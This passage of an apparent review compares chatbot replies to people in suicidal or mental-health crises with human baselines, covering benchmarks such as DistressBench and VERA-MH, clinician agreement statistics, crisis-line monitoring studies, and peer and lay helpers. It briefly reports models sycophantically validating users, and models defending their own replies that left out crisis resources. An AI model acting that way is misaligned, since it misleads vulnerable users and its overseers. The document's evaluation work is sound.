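Rein and colleagues found that models were far better at avoiding bad responses than at giving practical help. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria about avoiding harmful content and 98.2% of those about not moralising, but only 46.0% of those about calming the user with practical steps. They cite a separate 2026 benchmark in which Bentley and several co-authors, using different conversations, a different rubric and a different judge, found the same pattern of models recognising a crisis better than they act on it.

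The clinicians could see the rubric when they wrote their reference responses, which scored 98.7%, so Rein and colleagues decline to call that figure a human baseline. Drafting help from a language model doesn't explain the high score, since the few responses that clinicians wrote from scratch scored slightly higher (99.5%) than the rest (98.6%).

A real baseline would require clinicians who had never seen the rubric to answer the same messages. They would probably score well below 98.7%, partly for reasons unrelated to skill. Longer replies tend to meet more criteria, and Muse Spark 1.2 writes a median of 747 words, far more than a counsellor would type in a chat. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, the model fell from first place to seventh, though they think the adjustment goes too far because it also penalises useful content, such as a crisis number or a safety plan.

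Marking only the final reply could also penalise people, such as a counsellor who gave a crisis number two messages earlier and saw no need to repeat it. The same thing happens to models. Rein and colleagues examined a sample of conversations in which a model had recognised the crisis but missed a step towards help. In 21% of those with several turns, the model had offered a route to human help earlier but left it out of the final reply.

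The rubric also contains criteria that make sense only for a machine. Nearly every conversation has one that requires the reply to disclose that the writer is not a clinician or cannot replace professional care. A psychologist answering as herself would be right to leave this out, and would fail the criterion. A human baseline from *DistressBench* would require dropping these criteria, which is easy. Without them, the models' scores rise by 0.2 to 3.9 points and their ranking stays the same.

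VERA-MH, the rubric on which the late-night reply scored so poorly, has a similar limitation. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models but no human helpers. In their test, a language model plays 100 invented users, of whom 30 are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at none. They recommend two conversations per user, each up to 30 turns long. A second model then answers up to 35 questions about each conversation, starting with those about the most serious faults.

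Spring Health's *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation*, an announcement by the company that developed the test, argues that AI should face expectations as rigorous as those for clinicians. That is a reasonable demand for a written standard, but it leaves open whether clinicians themselves would earn "Best Practice" on all five dimensions. This would be fairly easy to test, because the simulated user responds to whatever text it receives, so a counsellor could take the chatbot's place for an afternoon. The dimension on respecting the limits of an AI would have to be dropped.

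### How far clinicians agree

The phrase "a professional standard" suggests that professionals would give the same verdict on the same reply. Rein and colleagues checked this by having three licensed clinicians mark 2,908 criteria independently. Any two of them agreed 83.4% of the time on average. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so researchers often report kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

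The observed agreement is pₒ and the agreement expected by chance is pₑ. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The clinicians' observed agreement was 83.4% and their kappa was 0.640, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 54% agreement. The difference between chance and observed agreement was 64% of the difference between chance and perfect agreement.

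Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when nearly every reply gets the same verdict. The clinicians gave matching answers on 85.9% of the criteria about moralising, but kappa was only 0.206 because models moralise so rarely that chance agreement was about 82%. Agreement was strong by both measures on whether a reply gave suitable resources (89.5%, kappa 0.771), since it is easy to check whether a reply includes a crisis number.

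The same clinicians barely agreed beyond chance when they judged replies as a whole. Kappa was about 0.03 for whether a reply was safe and about 0.05 for whether they would send it. Lopsided ratings may partly explain these low values, but Rein and colleagues considered the labels too unreliable to use in their results. The clinicians largely agreed on what a message contained but not on whether it was fit to send, which is the judgement that matters most to a developer deciding on a release.

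OpenAI also had clinicians mark replies as desirable or undesirable. It reports that they agreed 71% to 77% of the time and describes this reliability as fair. These percentages are not comparable with a kappa of 0.640, because kappa corrects for chance agreement. If half the replies were desirable, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If 80% were desirable, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be no higher than 0.28.

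Clinicians agree more when the questions are narrower, as the history of VERA-MH shows. In the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), pairs of clinicians gave the same rating 48% of the time on how well a chatbot detected risk, and 36% of the time on whether it took appropriate action. The AI judge was too generous, rating 88% of the behaviour as best practice, compared with 46% for the clinicians. It never used the worst rating, which the clinicians gave 7% of the time. The developers later broke the rubric into small questions, most of them yes-or-no.

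Bentley and colleagues then had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. The clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.77 on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, and the AI judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. Agreement clearly improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the earlier percentages were not corrected for chance. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained on the rubric and calibrated their ratings beforehand. Their agreement shows that people can learn to apply this rubric consistently, but clinicians elsewhere might still think its criteria are wrong.

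Disagreement of this size can lower any human baseline. Suppose a psychologist writes the reply she considers best and a colleague marks it. If they agree about as often as OpenAI's experts, he could fail roughly a quarter of her replies even if both are competent. A chatbot trained on the majority opinion of many clinicians might outscore her simply because it stays closer to the consensus. Similarly, the panel of three AI judges in *DistressBench* agreed with individual clinicians more closely (0.732) than the clinicians agreed with one another. Rein and colleagues do not conclude that the panel is more expert, because a majority of three averages out errors that a single rater would make.

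The models' preferences also often conflict with the clinicians' standard. Rein and colleagues showed models their own failed replies beside replies that met the missing criterion, without revealing the criterion, and the models usually preferred their own. Where the missing item was a resource, 39.4% of the models' explanations justified the omission. A model's defence of its own reply is poor evidence that the reply was right, and Rein and colleagues leave that as a clinical question. But a developer could dismiss the defence more easily if clinicians agreed on which replies to send.

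A professional standard is still useful. The three clinicians in *DistressBench* were unanimous on 75.0% of criteria, and those in the study by Bentley and colleagues on 74.7% of ratings. A developer could hold its chatbot strictly to the points on which every clinician agrees, and report the contested quarter separately instead of settling it by a two-to-one vote. A minimum standard could also reasonably prohibit behaviour that all of them call harmful.

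### When lay readers do the marking

In the study by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, trained crisis responders wrote replies and lay people rated them. Across four experiments, 556 raters recruited online judged how far each reply reflected the emotional state of the person it answered and how compassionate and impersonal it was, then chose the better of two replies. None of these ratings measured whether a reply recognized a danger or directed anyone to help.

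In the fourth experiment by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, raters found GPT-4's replies more responsive, meaning that they conveyed more understanding, validation and care. This partly explained the replies' higher compassion scores. The measure of validation includes agreeing with the person, which is harmless when someone shares good news but is a safety failure when a user believes that strangers are stealing their thoughts. The suicidologists behind SIRI-2 also marked down some replies that sound kind. A developer that used these lay ratings as its human baseline would risk rewarding the kind of reply that all nine models in the SIRI-2 rerun overrated.

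## Crisis-line workers observed on real calls

Crisis-line workers talk to real people and can't revise what they've said, unlike therapists answering written test cases. Researchers have listened in on thousands of these calls, so there is evidence of what these workers do on the job as well as how they score on tests.

### Who answers

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, called the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline until 2022, is a federally funded network of independent local centres that Americans can call, text or chat with. *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers* (Matthews, Brooks Holliday and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2025 survey of the leaders of all 206 centres, of whom 159 replied. At 74% of the responding centres, every counsellor is a paid employee. A quarter mix paid staff with volunteers, and one centre relies on volunteers alone. Most counsellors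 also do other work during a shift, because 83% of the centres answer additional lines, such as local mental health numbers or information lines about food and housing.

Crisis lines disagree about what makes a good call. The main German line, TelefonSeelsorge, relies on part-time volunteers, promises anonymity and favours non-directive listening. It requires neither a standardised risk assessment nor an attempt at rescue. *Depression stigma and management of suicidal callers* (Heinz, Mergl and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 893 of its counsellors. Just one reported asking about suicide in every call, and about a quarter said they asked only if the caller brought it up. Only 10.5% of the line's counsellors took part, so the exact shares are unreliable, but the line's policy does differ from American policy, which requires counsellors to raise the subject of suicide.

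Training varies too. American centres run their own courses, and some add Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST), a standard programme that has been tested in a randomised trial. In a survey by CrisisCrowd, a counsellors' initiative, some counsellors reported monthly coaching and regular classes, while others reported going months without further training. The survey shows that practice is uneven, but it can't establish how common each pattern is.

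Helpers' experience may matter more than whether they are paid. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviewed 33 studies, including one of suicide prevention centres in Quebec. In the Quebec study, suicide risk rose during 5.4% of calls taken by helpers with more than 140 hours of experience and 12.2% of calls taken by less experienced helpers. Volunteers and paid staff had similar results. In an American study of callers at imminent risk, volunteers had over twice the odds of paid staff of sending emergency services without the caller's cooperation. However, volunteers worked fewer hours, and helpers who worked more hours per week tended to make fewer such interventions.

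### How silent monitoring works

In silent monitoring, researchers listen to live calls unannounced and rate what the helper does. *RAND's Silent Monitoring Protocol for Assessing Suicide Crisis Line Call Content*, by Jaycox, Ramchand and colleagues, describes one version step by step.

Monitors first check that a call qualifies. They skip calls from children, from people too confused or intoxicated to consent, and from anyone who objects, as well as calls taken by counsellors who aren't in the study. These exclusions probably make the service look slightly better than it is, since they remove some of the hardest calls and perhaps some of the weaker counsellors.

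For each question about suicide, the monitor records whether the counsellor asked it or the caller volunteered the answer, and whether the counsellor followed up. The monitor also rates the counsellor's manner, including empathy, respect and condescension, and the caller's distress at the start and end of the call. If a caller is at imminent risk and nobody has addressed the risk by the end of the call, the monitor can alert a supervisor.

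Two raters tested the form on the same 18 calls. They agreed 80% of the time on current suicidal thoughts and 94% on past attempts, but only 50% on the quality of rapport. Their intraclass correlation (1 means perfect agreement) was zero on whether the counsellor let the caller talk about feelings. That may only be because nearly every counsellor did, leaving too little variation for the correlation to detect agreement. Even so, a count of questions asked is more trustworthy than a rating of warmth.

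### The calls of 2003 and 2004

The most quoted failure rates come from Mishara, Chagnon and Daigle (2007), in *Comparing models of helper behavior to actual practice in telephone crisis intervention*. They monitored 2,611 calls to 14 centres in the 1-800-SUICIDE network, the forerunner of the Lifeline. The best-known results are based on 1,431 crisis calls from August 2003 to May 2004.

Helpers did not ask 723 of those 1,431 callers (50.5%) about suicide, according to the summary in *Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers* (Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007). Suicidal thoughts came up with 474 callers, and in 46% of those calls the helper did not ask about means. In 159 calls, the helper knew that the caller was considering suicide and had already chosen a method. Helpers asked only 30 of these callers whether an attempt was under way.

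Hoffberg and colleagues report that 15.6% of the calls, or about 220, fell below minimum standards of acceptability, for example because the helper showed no empathy or respect. In four calls the helper told the caller to go ahead and kill himself. In two cases the research team started a rescue because a caller was at imminent risk and the helper had not acted. *Suicide help lines* (2007), a Marginal Revolution blog post, quotes a newspaper account that 72 callers waited on hold until they gave up and that helpers screamed at or were rude to 76. The account also counts 33 evident suicide attempts during calls but only six rescue efforts, partly because some callers broke off contact.

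The four worst calls amount to about one in 360. A chatbot that urged suicide in one of every 360 crisis conversations would match this human baseline and still fall below the floor. About 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so that rate would mean more than 3,000 such replies a week.

The 50.5% is harder to judge. Some callers' crises may have involved no hint of suicide, so the helper may have seen no reason to ask. But the American Association of Suicidology's accreditation guidelines and the centres' own procedures called for risk assessment, so not asking was a lapse by the services' own standards. Another study that Joiner and colleagues describe suggests that such lapses can leave suicidal callers unrecognised. Researchers followed up 801 callers whom crisis centres had classed as non-suicidal without a risk assessment. Fifty-two of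 them (6.5%) said they had been having suicidal thoughts when they called, and 27 of the 52 said they had told the crisis worker.

Yet many callers improved during the monitored calls. By the end, monitors judged 52.3% of them less confused and more decided about what to do next, 48.7% less helpless, and 40% more hopeful. When a caller's state changed, it generally improved.

Doctors and therapists also fail to ask. Joiner and colleagues point to studies from the 1990s in which mental health professionals and primary care physicians neglected risk assessment or didn't pursue what patients told them, but they give no rates to compare with the 50.5%. Getting a comparable figure would require something like actors posing as patients on unannounced clinic visits. The therapists' 93% on Moore and colleagues' written messages is no substitute, because a clinician who recognises the right reply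 on paper may still not ask in a rushed appointment.

### After the standards changed

The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline acted quickly on the findings. Its *Suicide Risk Assessment Standards* (2007) required workers to ask every caller about suicide and carry out a full assessment if the answer was yes. The assessment covers the desire to die, the capability to act, the intent to act, and buffers such as social support or reasons for living. Joiner and colleagues explain that desire alone is a poor guide to danger because it is common among people who call crisis lines. Concern should rise when it occurs with capability or intent. The Lifeline expected all its centres to comply by September 2007.

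The next large round of monitoring was part of the ASIST trial, which Gould, Cross and colleagues published as *Impact of applied suicide intervention skills training* (2013). Seventeen centres received the training at staggered times, so those still waiting could serve as a comparison. Monitors listened to 1,507 calls between June 2008 and December 2009 and rated how callers changed. Hoffberg and colleagues compare the results for counsellors with and without the training as follows.

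| Change in the caller during the call | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Less suicidal | 1.74 | 1.39–2.18 |
| Less overwhelmed | 1.46 | 1.18–1.82 |
| More hopeful | 1.35 | 1.04–1.77 |
| Less depressed | 1.31 | 1.01–1.71 |

An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. If 30% of callers became less suicidal when they spoke to an untrained counsellor, an odds ratio of 1.74 would mean that about 43% did so with a trained one. That would be a substantial benefit, although two of the four intervals only just exclude an odds ratio of 1, which would mean no effect.

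Trained counsellors differed from the others on only six of 23 measures. Their calls were longer, and they more often explored callers' reasons for living and ambivalence about dying. They were no more likely to ask about suicide plans, intent or earlier attempts. A summary that the State of Oregon (2014) sent to its trainers adds that counsellors in both groups too often left out risk assessment, even though the policy of asking every caller was at least a year old by then.

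Ramchand, Jaycox and colleagues monitored 241 calls in 2014 at ten Californian centres, only some of which belonged to the Lifeline (*Characteristics and Proximal Outcomes of Calls Made to Suicide Crisis Hotlines*, 2016). Counsellors at member centres asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls, compared with 52% at other centres, and about past attempts in 27%, compared with 10%. The 52% is close to the rate in 2003 and 2004, so the 2007 standards may have made a difference at the centres bound by them. However, the comparison covers only ten centres in one state, and centres that joined the Lifeline may have been better to begin with. Some callers will also have disclosed their thoughts before the counsellor could ask.

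Ramchand and colleagues emphasise how much centres vary. The share of callers at risk of suicide ranged from 3% to 57%, too wide a gap to be due to chance. Other differences are less convincing. Distress fell in 28% of calls at one centre and 64% at another, with an average of 43%. But with only about 24 calls per centre, the best and worst of ten centres would typically differ by about 31 points even if the true rate were 43% everywhere. The actual gap was 36 points. Ranking individual centres would require many more calls.

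Today's rules are more detailed. Under the guide to 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, counsellors must ask everyone, in their own words if they wish, about thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and about any action taken that day to harm themselves. The guide recommends asking within about five minutes, or five to seven messages by chat or text. By that rule, the late-night reply about unpaid bills is not yet a failure, because the chatbot still has several messages left to ask. However, the policy's rationale doesn't fully apply to the chatbot. Counsellors must ask because the person has contacted a suicide prevention service, which the late-night user had not done.

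The policy also treats emergency services as a last resort, particularly when the caller hasn't agreed to them. Vibrant, which administers the network, reports in its *Imminent Risk Data White Paper* (2024) that they have historically been used in under 2% of calls. That figure covers all callers, most of whom are in no immediate danger. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016) cites an earlier study of eight centres, in which counsellors initiated a rescue for 37.9% of callers who had taken some action to kill themselves just before calling. Neither number shows how often counsellors made the right decision, because a low rate could reflect skilful de-escalation or missed emergencies.

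No one appears to have repeated the monitoring nationally under the current policy. The newest monitored calls in the review by Hoffberg and colleagues, whose search ran to May 2018, are the Californian ones from 2014. A 2025 evaluation of the Lifeline, also led by Gould, cites no silent-monitoring study more recent than the ASIST trial. So a developer who says that crisis workers fail to ask half the time is describing an earlier network, with mostly different staff and different rules. The current rate isn't known with confidence and could be far better.

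The federal government's regular statistics don't cover what crisis-line workers say to the people who contact them. The agency that runs the programme measures its capacity by volume, the share of contacts answered and waiting time. *Suicide Prevention* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats from July 2022 to September 2025. Call volume rose by about 87% over that period and text volume by about 260%. Of the centre leaders who gave staffing figures to Matthews and colleagues, 71% called their centre understaffed, but the effect of these shortages on the quality of calls is still unknown.

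### Whether the calls help

Callers rate the service highly. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 suicidal callers about two weeks after their calls in 2020 and 2021. Of these, 97.7% said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves, a little or a lot. Most of the others said they hadn't been at risk of acting on their thoughts.

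These ratings are a poor measure of how often counsellors fail, because counsellors recruited the callers. Counsellors identified which callers were suicidal and, at the end of the call, asked for permission to pass on their details. A counsellor who never raised the subject of suicide would often not have known that the caller qualified, so the study tends to miss this lapse, which Mishara and colleagues counted. Callers who hung up in anger could not take part, and counsellors did not approach anyone who needed emergency services. The ratings are good evidence that many suicidal people value these calls, but they don't measure what share of all calls goes well.

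Suicidal thoughts had returned for 40.8% of the callers by the time of the interview. This doesn't show that the calls failed, since such thoughts often come back and there was no comparison group of similar people who hadn't called.

Hoffberg and colleagues rated 80% of the crisis-line studies they reviewed at high risk of bias and only one at low risk. Only two were randomised trials. Many studies left out the callers in greatest danger, and about half measured nothing after the call ended. People tend to call when they feel worst, so some would have felt better an hour later without any help. The ASIST trial avoids this problem by comparing callers with other callers, but it therefore measures the benefit of the training rather than of the call itself.

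Results also depend on what researchers measure, since a service can comfort most of its callers without changing the danger in most cases. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a scoping review, found reduced suicidal distress in all nine of its studies of telephone lines, although they assessed it in very different ways. In the Quebec study, monitors used a seven-point scale to rate how close callers were to acting. Urgency fell in 16% of calls, stayed the same in 76% and rose in about 8%.

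Written conversations resemble chatbot use more closely than calls do, but there is less evidence on them. Hoffberg and colleagues found three studies of crisis chat and none of text lines. In the one study devoted entirely to chat outcomes, researchers analysed 526 logs and judged that 20.2% of users seemed to feel better by the end, while 33.1% said they didn't. Later surveys are more favourable. In one cited by Gould and colleagues, nearly 90% of text-line users who completed the survey found the conversation helpful. For *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* (2026), LaForge, Teo and colleagues interviewed 39 young adults who had had suicidal thoughts, about two-thirds of whom had used such services. Interviewees liked the privacy and the chance to edit what they wrote, but disliked generic replies that seemed copied and pasted.

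Evidence on whether crisis lines prevent suicide deaths has improved recently. RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* reported that no empirical study had shown that crisis lines reduce a community's suicide rate. In April 2026, a study in the medical journal *JAMA* found that suicide deaths among 15- to 23-year-olds were 11% lower than expected between July 2022, when the 988 hotline began, and December 2024, a difference of nearly 4,400 deaths. *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (Shastri, 2026) reports that the researchers predicted the expected deaths from records going back to 1999. The gap was larger in the ten states where call volume had grown most and smaller among people over 65, who use the line less. England, which had no comparable line, saw no similar change.

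These checks make it more likely that 988 saved lives, though the researchers can't rule out other causes. The launch also brought publicity, money and links to local crisis teams. Even if 988 caused the whole decline, the result would not show what counsellors said or which parts of a call mattered.

### How a call can skip steps and still help

In the ASIST trial, callers did better with trained counsellors, even though these counsellors asked no more of the standard risk questions than other counsellors did. That result is hard to explain for anyone who scores conversations with a checklist. The companion paper to Mishara and colleagues' study, as summarized by Jaycox and colleagues, similarly found that callers improved more when the helper showed empathy and respect and worked through problems with them.

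Callers' own accounts gave a similar result. In the interviews by Gould and colleagues, having made a safety plan or received a referral was not significantly related to whether suicidal thoughts came back. Callers who rated the counsellor's warmth, problem-solving and handling of safety more highly had fewer recurrences. But they gave those ratings about two weeks after the call, when they already knew whether the thoughts had returned, and people who are doing well may remember a counsellor more kindly. Because the ratings also covered the handling of safety, these findings don't show that counsellors can ignore it.

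This is partly because some steps matter enormously to a few callers and very little to everyone else. The newspaper account of the 2003–2004 calls reported 33 evident suicide attempts among 1,431 calls (2.3%). If every helper had asked whether an attempt was in progress, callers' average mood at the end of the call would barely have changed, even if the question had saved several lives, so a study of average distress can't show that such a question is unnecessary.

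Other steps serve a goal that a good counsellor can reach in another way. A safety plan, for example, is supposed to leave the caller with ways to cope and people to turn to. A long conversation about reasons for living and a sister who would pick up the phone might do much the same. A checklist may then penalise a call that worked because it produced nothing a rater would recognise as a plan.

Chatbot evaluators should therefore not use the number of completed steps to measure how much a conversation helped. They should score the emergency steps separately and strictly. These steps are asking about suicide, finding out whether the user has already acted, and giving the user a way to reach human help. VERA-MH's separate ratings suit this better than the weighted total in *DistressBench*. For the remaining steps, evaluators would need evidence that users do better when a chatbot completes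 them, and that evidence can't come from crisis-line research.

The evidence that people benefit from crisis calls with missing steps does not excuse a chatbot that skips them, because it concerns human helpers, mostly on the telephone. A counsellor who doesn't ask a question may still hear that the caller is crying or slurring, and may have a supervisor in the next room. A text chatbot has only the user's words, so it loses more information when it misses a question. Software can also easily ask every time, but young adults complained to LaForge and colleagues about scripted replies, which suggests that a chatbot could complete every step and still drive people away.

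Suppose the developer from the earlier example measures its chatbot on whole conversations and finds that it asks about suicide 79% of the time. That rate is far higher than that of the helpers in 2003 and 2004, and about the same as that of the Californian Lifeline centres in 2014. But the chatbot would still violate the Lifeline's current policy in about one conversation in five. The comparison with 2014 is also uncertain, because people who ring a crisis line have already signalled that something is badly wrong, while a chatbot often has to detect this during a conversation about something else.

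## Peer supporters and ordinary people

Like a chatbot, a friend often has to notice signs of danger during a conversation about something else, so the "average peer" is a natural comparison group for chatbots. But the phrase covers people who differ widely in their training and in how well they know the person they are helping. Peer supporters help through a service that trains them, sometimes for less than an hour. Friends, relatives and members of support forums usually have no training. Forum members also lack a friend's or relative's knowledge of the person and see only a post.

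### Peer supporters with some training

7 Cups is an online platform where people in distress chat anonymously with volunteers called listeners. Shah, Holt and colleagues (2022) report in *Modeling Motivational Interviewing Strategies On An Online Peer-to-Peer Counseling Platform* that listeners train for 30 to 60 minutes and must pass an exam. The researchers labelled 14,797 messages from 734 chats by counselling technique, then trained software to label millions more. Users were more satisfied when the listener reflected their words back to them or praised something they had done. Listeners asked more open questions as they gained experience.

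Satisfaction ratings are weak evidence of safety, because users can't mark a listener down for failing to ask a question that they didn't think of themselves. Listeners also very rarely challenged users. Fewer than 50 labelled messages confronted the user, and fewer than 50 raised a concern. Motivational interviewing, the counselling style behind much of the platform's training, discourages both, so their rarity may reflect good training, but it may also mean that listeners left worrying remarks unchallenged.

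*Multi-Level Feedback Generation with Large Language Models for Empowering Novice Peer Counselors* (2024) lists typical mistakes by beginners: giving advice too early, talking too long about themselves, and validating opinions or biases that don't deserve it. Researchers would call the last mistake sycophancy if a chatbot made it.

### When professionals review the same conversations

In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?*, 12 trained peer supporters in Singapore each chatted for about half an hour with a distressed client simulated by GPT-4o. Six mental health professionals then reviewed two recordings each. They praised the supporters for paraphrasing, reassuring the client that such feelings were normal, and briefly mentioning their own lives. But they also saw supporters give advice before understanding the problem, assume feelings the client hadn't expressed, and miss signs of distress.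 This worried them most when the client showed a possible sign of risk, such as telling one supporter about wanting to escape everything.

The supporters saw their own conduct differently. They said they avoided giving advice and chose not to probe when the client gave a vague answer. One described trying to make the client feel that they were in it together, but the professional who reviewed the conversation thought it resembled coaching. Another supporter's replies seemed so scripted that the reviewer wondered whether an AI had written them.

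Only one professional reviewed each conversation, so the study can't show whether a second would have made the same criticisms. Nine of the supporters also used some replies suggested by an AI, so the conversations were not entirely their own work. The study reports very poor agreement between supporters and professionals on whether the simulated client seemed natural (a kappa of −0.24), but this doesn't measure how far they disagreed about the supporters' replies.

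*Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* treats the professionals' views as one perspective rather than the benchmark. Peer support emphasises equality and shared experience, so a practical tip or a personal story may be good support even if a counsellor would avoid it. Professional training also draws heavily on Western traditions that encourage explicit talk about feelings, while people in Singapore often express distress indirectly.

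*How do professionals and non-professionals respond to non-suicidal self-injury?*, a study of young psychiatric outpatients in Singapore, found that the patients described more unhelpful than helpful responses from both professionals and non-professionals. They often complained that professionals prescribed solutions and overlooked patients' emotional needs, which is very close to what the professionals in the other study said about peers.

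Neither group should therefore set the standard alone. The people who receive support are the best judges of whether a reply felt cold, preachy or rushed, but they are poor judges of missed danger, so professionals' opinion should count for more on that question. Mental health first aid is the help that members of the public give until professional help arrives or the crisis passes. Its guidelines already recommend an action only if both professional experts and people with lived experience endorse it.

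### What friends and relatives do

The best figures on friends and relatives come from *Supportive actions towards people with mental health problems in the community* (Jorm, Reavley and colleagues, 2026), which reports a 2025 survey of 6,045 Australian adults and compares helpers' behaviour with those guidelines. The survey asked people who had recently helped someone what they did, and people who had recently had a mental health problem what their helper did. The table gives the answers about suicide risk.

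| Action | Helpers who said they did it | People helped who said it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about suicidal thoughts | 73.2% | 41.8% |
| Asked about a plan | 43.6% | 23.8% |
| Urged professional help (immediate risk) | 93.0% | 83.8% |
| Made sure the person was not left alone (immediate risk) | 91.1% | 65.4% |
| Said how much suicide would hurt family and friends (not recommended) | 61.4% | 49.6% |
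| Tried to make the person see that suicide is wrong (not recommended) | 41.4% | 34.7% |

The survey did not match helpers with the people they had helped, so the two columns describe different relationships. Helpers may remember their own behavior as better than it was, and people in a crisis may forget what someone asked them. The helpers were also answering about someone they suspected was suicidal. A suicidal person whose friend suspected nothing would appear only in the second column, and would probably report that nobody asked.

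So the true rate at which friends ask about suicide is probably between 42% and 73%. At the top of that range, they would come close to the 77% rate for Californian Lifeline counsellors in 2014, and at the bottom they would do worse than the crisis-line helpers of 2003 and 2004. The comparison is rough because monitors listened to those calls, while the survey relies on memory. The second column also leaves out people whom nobody tried to help, who made up 28% of those with a mental health problem.

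Ordinary helpers look much worse in an earlier Australian survey. In *Quality of assistance provided by members of the Australian public*, Jorm, Nicholas and colleagues (2019) asked people to describe in their own words how they had helped a distressed relative or friend. They scored 932 answers from 0 to 12 against the first aid guidelines, and the averages were between 2.5 and 2.8. Much of the contrast probably comes from the method. When people are given a list of actions, they remember more of what they did, but they are also more likely to claim things they didn't do. With an open question, someone who sat up all night with a friend may say only "I was there for her" and get a very low score.

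The earlier survey also asked people what they would do for an imaginary person in distress. The quality of these intentions correlated only 0.28 with the quality of the help they had actually given, explaining about 8% of its variation. A developer who builds a lay baseline by asking volunteers how they would answer a written message should expect a similar gap between their answers and what they would actually do.

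Written standards conflict on how to respond to delusions. The first aid guidelines recommend listening to someone's experiences even when they aren't based in reality, and advise against trying to convince the person that their beliefs are false. Of the helpers, 94.8% said they had listened, and 46.8% said they had also tried to convince the person. Moore and colleagues required a reply to correct the user who claimed to be dead, so a friend who followed the first aid guidelines could fail their test.

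There is less evidence on how people respond to self-harm. Rheinberger, Mahony and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Young Women Perceive Adult Responses*, interviewed 27 young women in Australia who had harmed themselves. More than half described an adult dismissing their self-harm, for example by joking or never mentioning it again. Some said they had then harmed themselves more severely or attempted suicide. The adults included parents, teachers and health professionals but no friends or partners, so the findings can't be used as evidence of how peers respond. Whether a young person tells an adult or a peer seems to matter. In an earlier study cited by Rheinberger and colleagues, self-harm became less severe only among young people who had told an adult, while seeking help for emotional problems became more likely only among those who had told a peer.

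Many people nevertheless find it helpful to tell someone close to them. *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults* covers 812 people who had told someone about their suicidal thoughts. Of these, 65.5% had told a partner, friend or relative, and 34.8% had told a mental health professional. They gave personal connections an average helpfulness rating of 3.74 and professionals 4.01, a small gap compared with the spread of ratings within each group. Partners averaged 3.83 and parents 3.52. People probably avoid telling relatives who would respond badly, so the average relative might be less helpful.

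### Replies from strangers on support forums

Forum replies are easier to study because the text remains available. In *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) used posts from TalkLife, a peer-support network, and from 55 mental health forums on Reddit. They scored each reply from 0 to 2 on three things: expressing warmth or concern, showing an understanding of the person's feelings, and asking about feelings the post hadn't mentioned. The scores add up to a total out of 6.

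Across 235,000 TalkLife exchanges about mental health, the average reply scored 1.09. In a smaller set marked by trained annotators, only 27% of TalkLife replies and 16% of Reddit replies asked about the person's feelings or experiences at all. Users didn't improve with practice alone. Over three years, their expressions of warmth and concern fell by 36%, and their other two scores barely changed.

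This scheme gives a zero both to insults and to replies that offer only advice, so a low score doesn't mean that a reply was hostile or useless. Sharma and colleagues also didn't separate out posts about suicide, so their results can't show how often forum members ask about it.

The study found a reason forum members might avoid questions. Replies that asked specific questions about someone's feelings received 44% fewer likes from the original poster, although they drew 47% more responses. Warm or understanding replies received more likes. If votes on other forums follow the same pattern, the most popular replies will contain fewer questions than a good supporter would ask, which is a problem for researchers who use top-voted replies as their human baseline.

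### Peers compared with AI

Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared people's replies with an AI's, but other researchers have studied how peers' replies change when an AI helps write them. *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* (2022) describes an experiment in which TalkLife users wrote replies with or without AI feedback. Other TalkLife users compared the replies, and software scored them on the same 0-to-6 scale. The researchers used both methods because users could say which replies seemed empathic to them but had little training in what psychologists mean by empathy.

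*PeerPen* (2026) tested a similar writing assistant with 15 participants. The assistant made replying less of a burden and suggested new ways to phrase support, but participants wanted to decide for themselves what to say and worried that AI involvement would damage trust. The study concludes that a reply's value depends on more than the quality of its text, because how someone wrote it affects what it means as an act of support. Blind ratings can't capture this, because raters don't know whether anyone took the trouble to write the reply.

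Peers can also draw on their own experiences. *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (2026) compared online community members' replies to family caregivers with replies from an AI told to write like a peer. Words about anxiety made up 1.7% of the AI's text and 0.4% of the human text, and words about sadness were about twice as common in the AI's text. The AI named the caregiver's feelings, while the human replies contained more personal stories and accounts of similar experiences.

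Shared experience complicates any scoring that treats peers and chatbots alike. On the scale used for TalkLife, a supporter who mentions also having anxiety attacks gets full marks for understanding. A chatbot would have to lie to earn the same marks. Evaluators who use a peer baseline should therefore drop credit for shared experience.

### The crowd as a baseline for sycophancy

Early tests of sycophancy checked whether a model would agree with a user's false statement, such as a wrong capital city. Personal advice has no answer key, so researchers compared models' advice with what people had told the same advice-seekers. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a test that makes this comparison in two ways.

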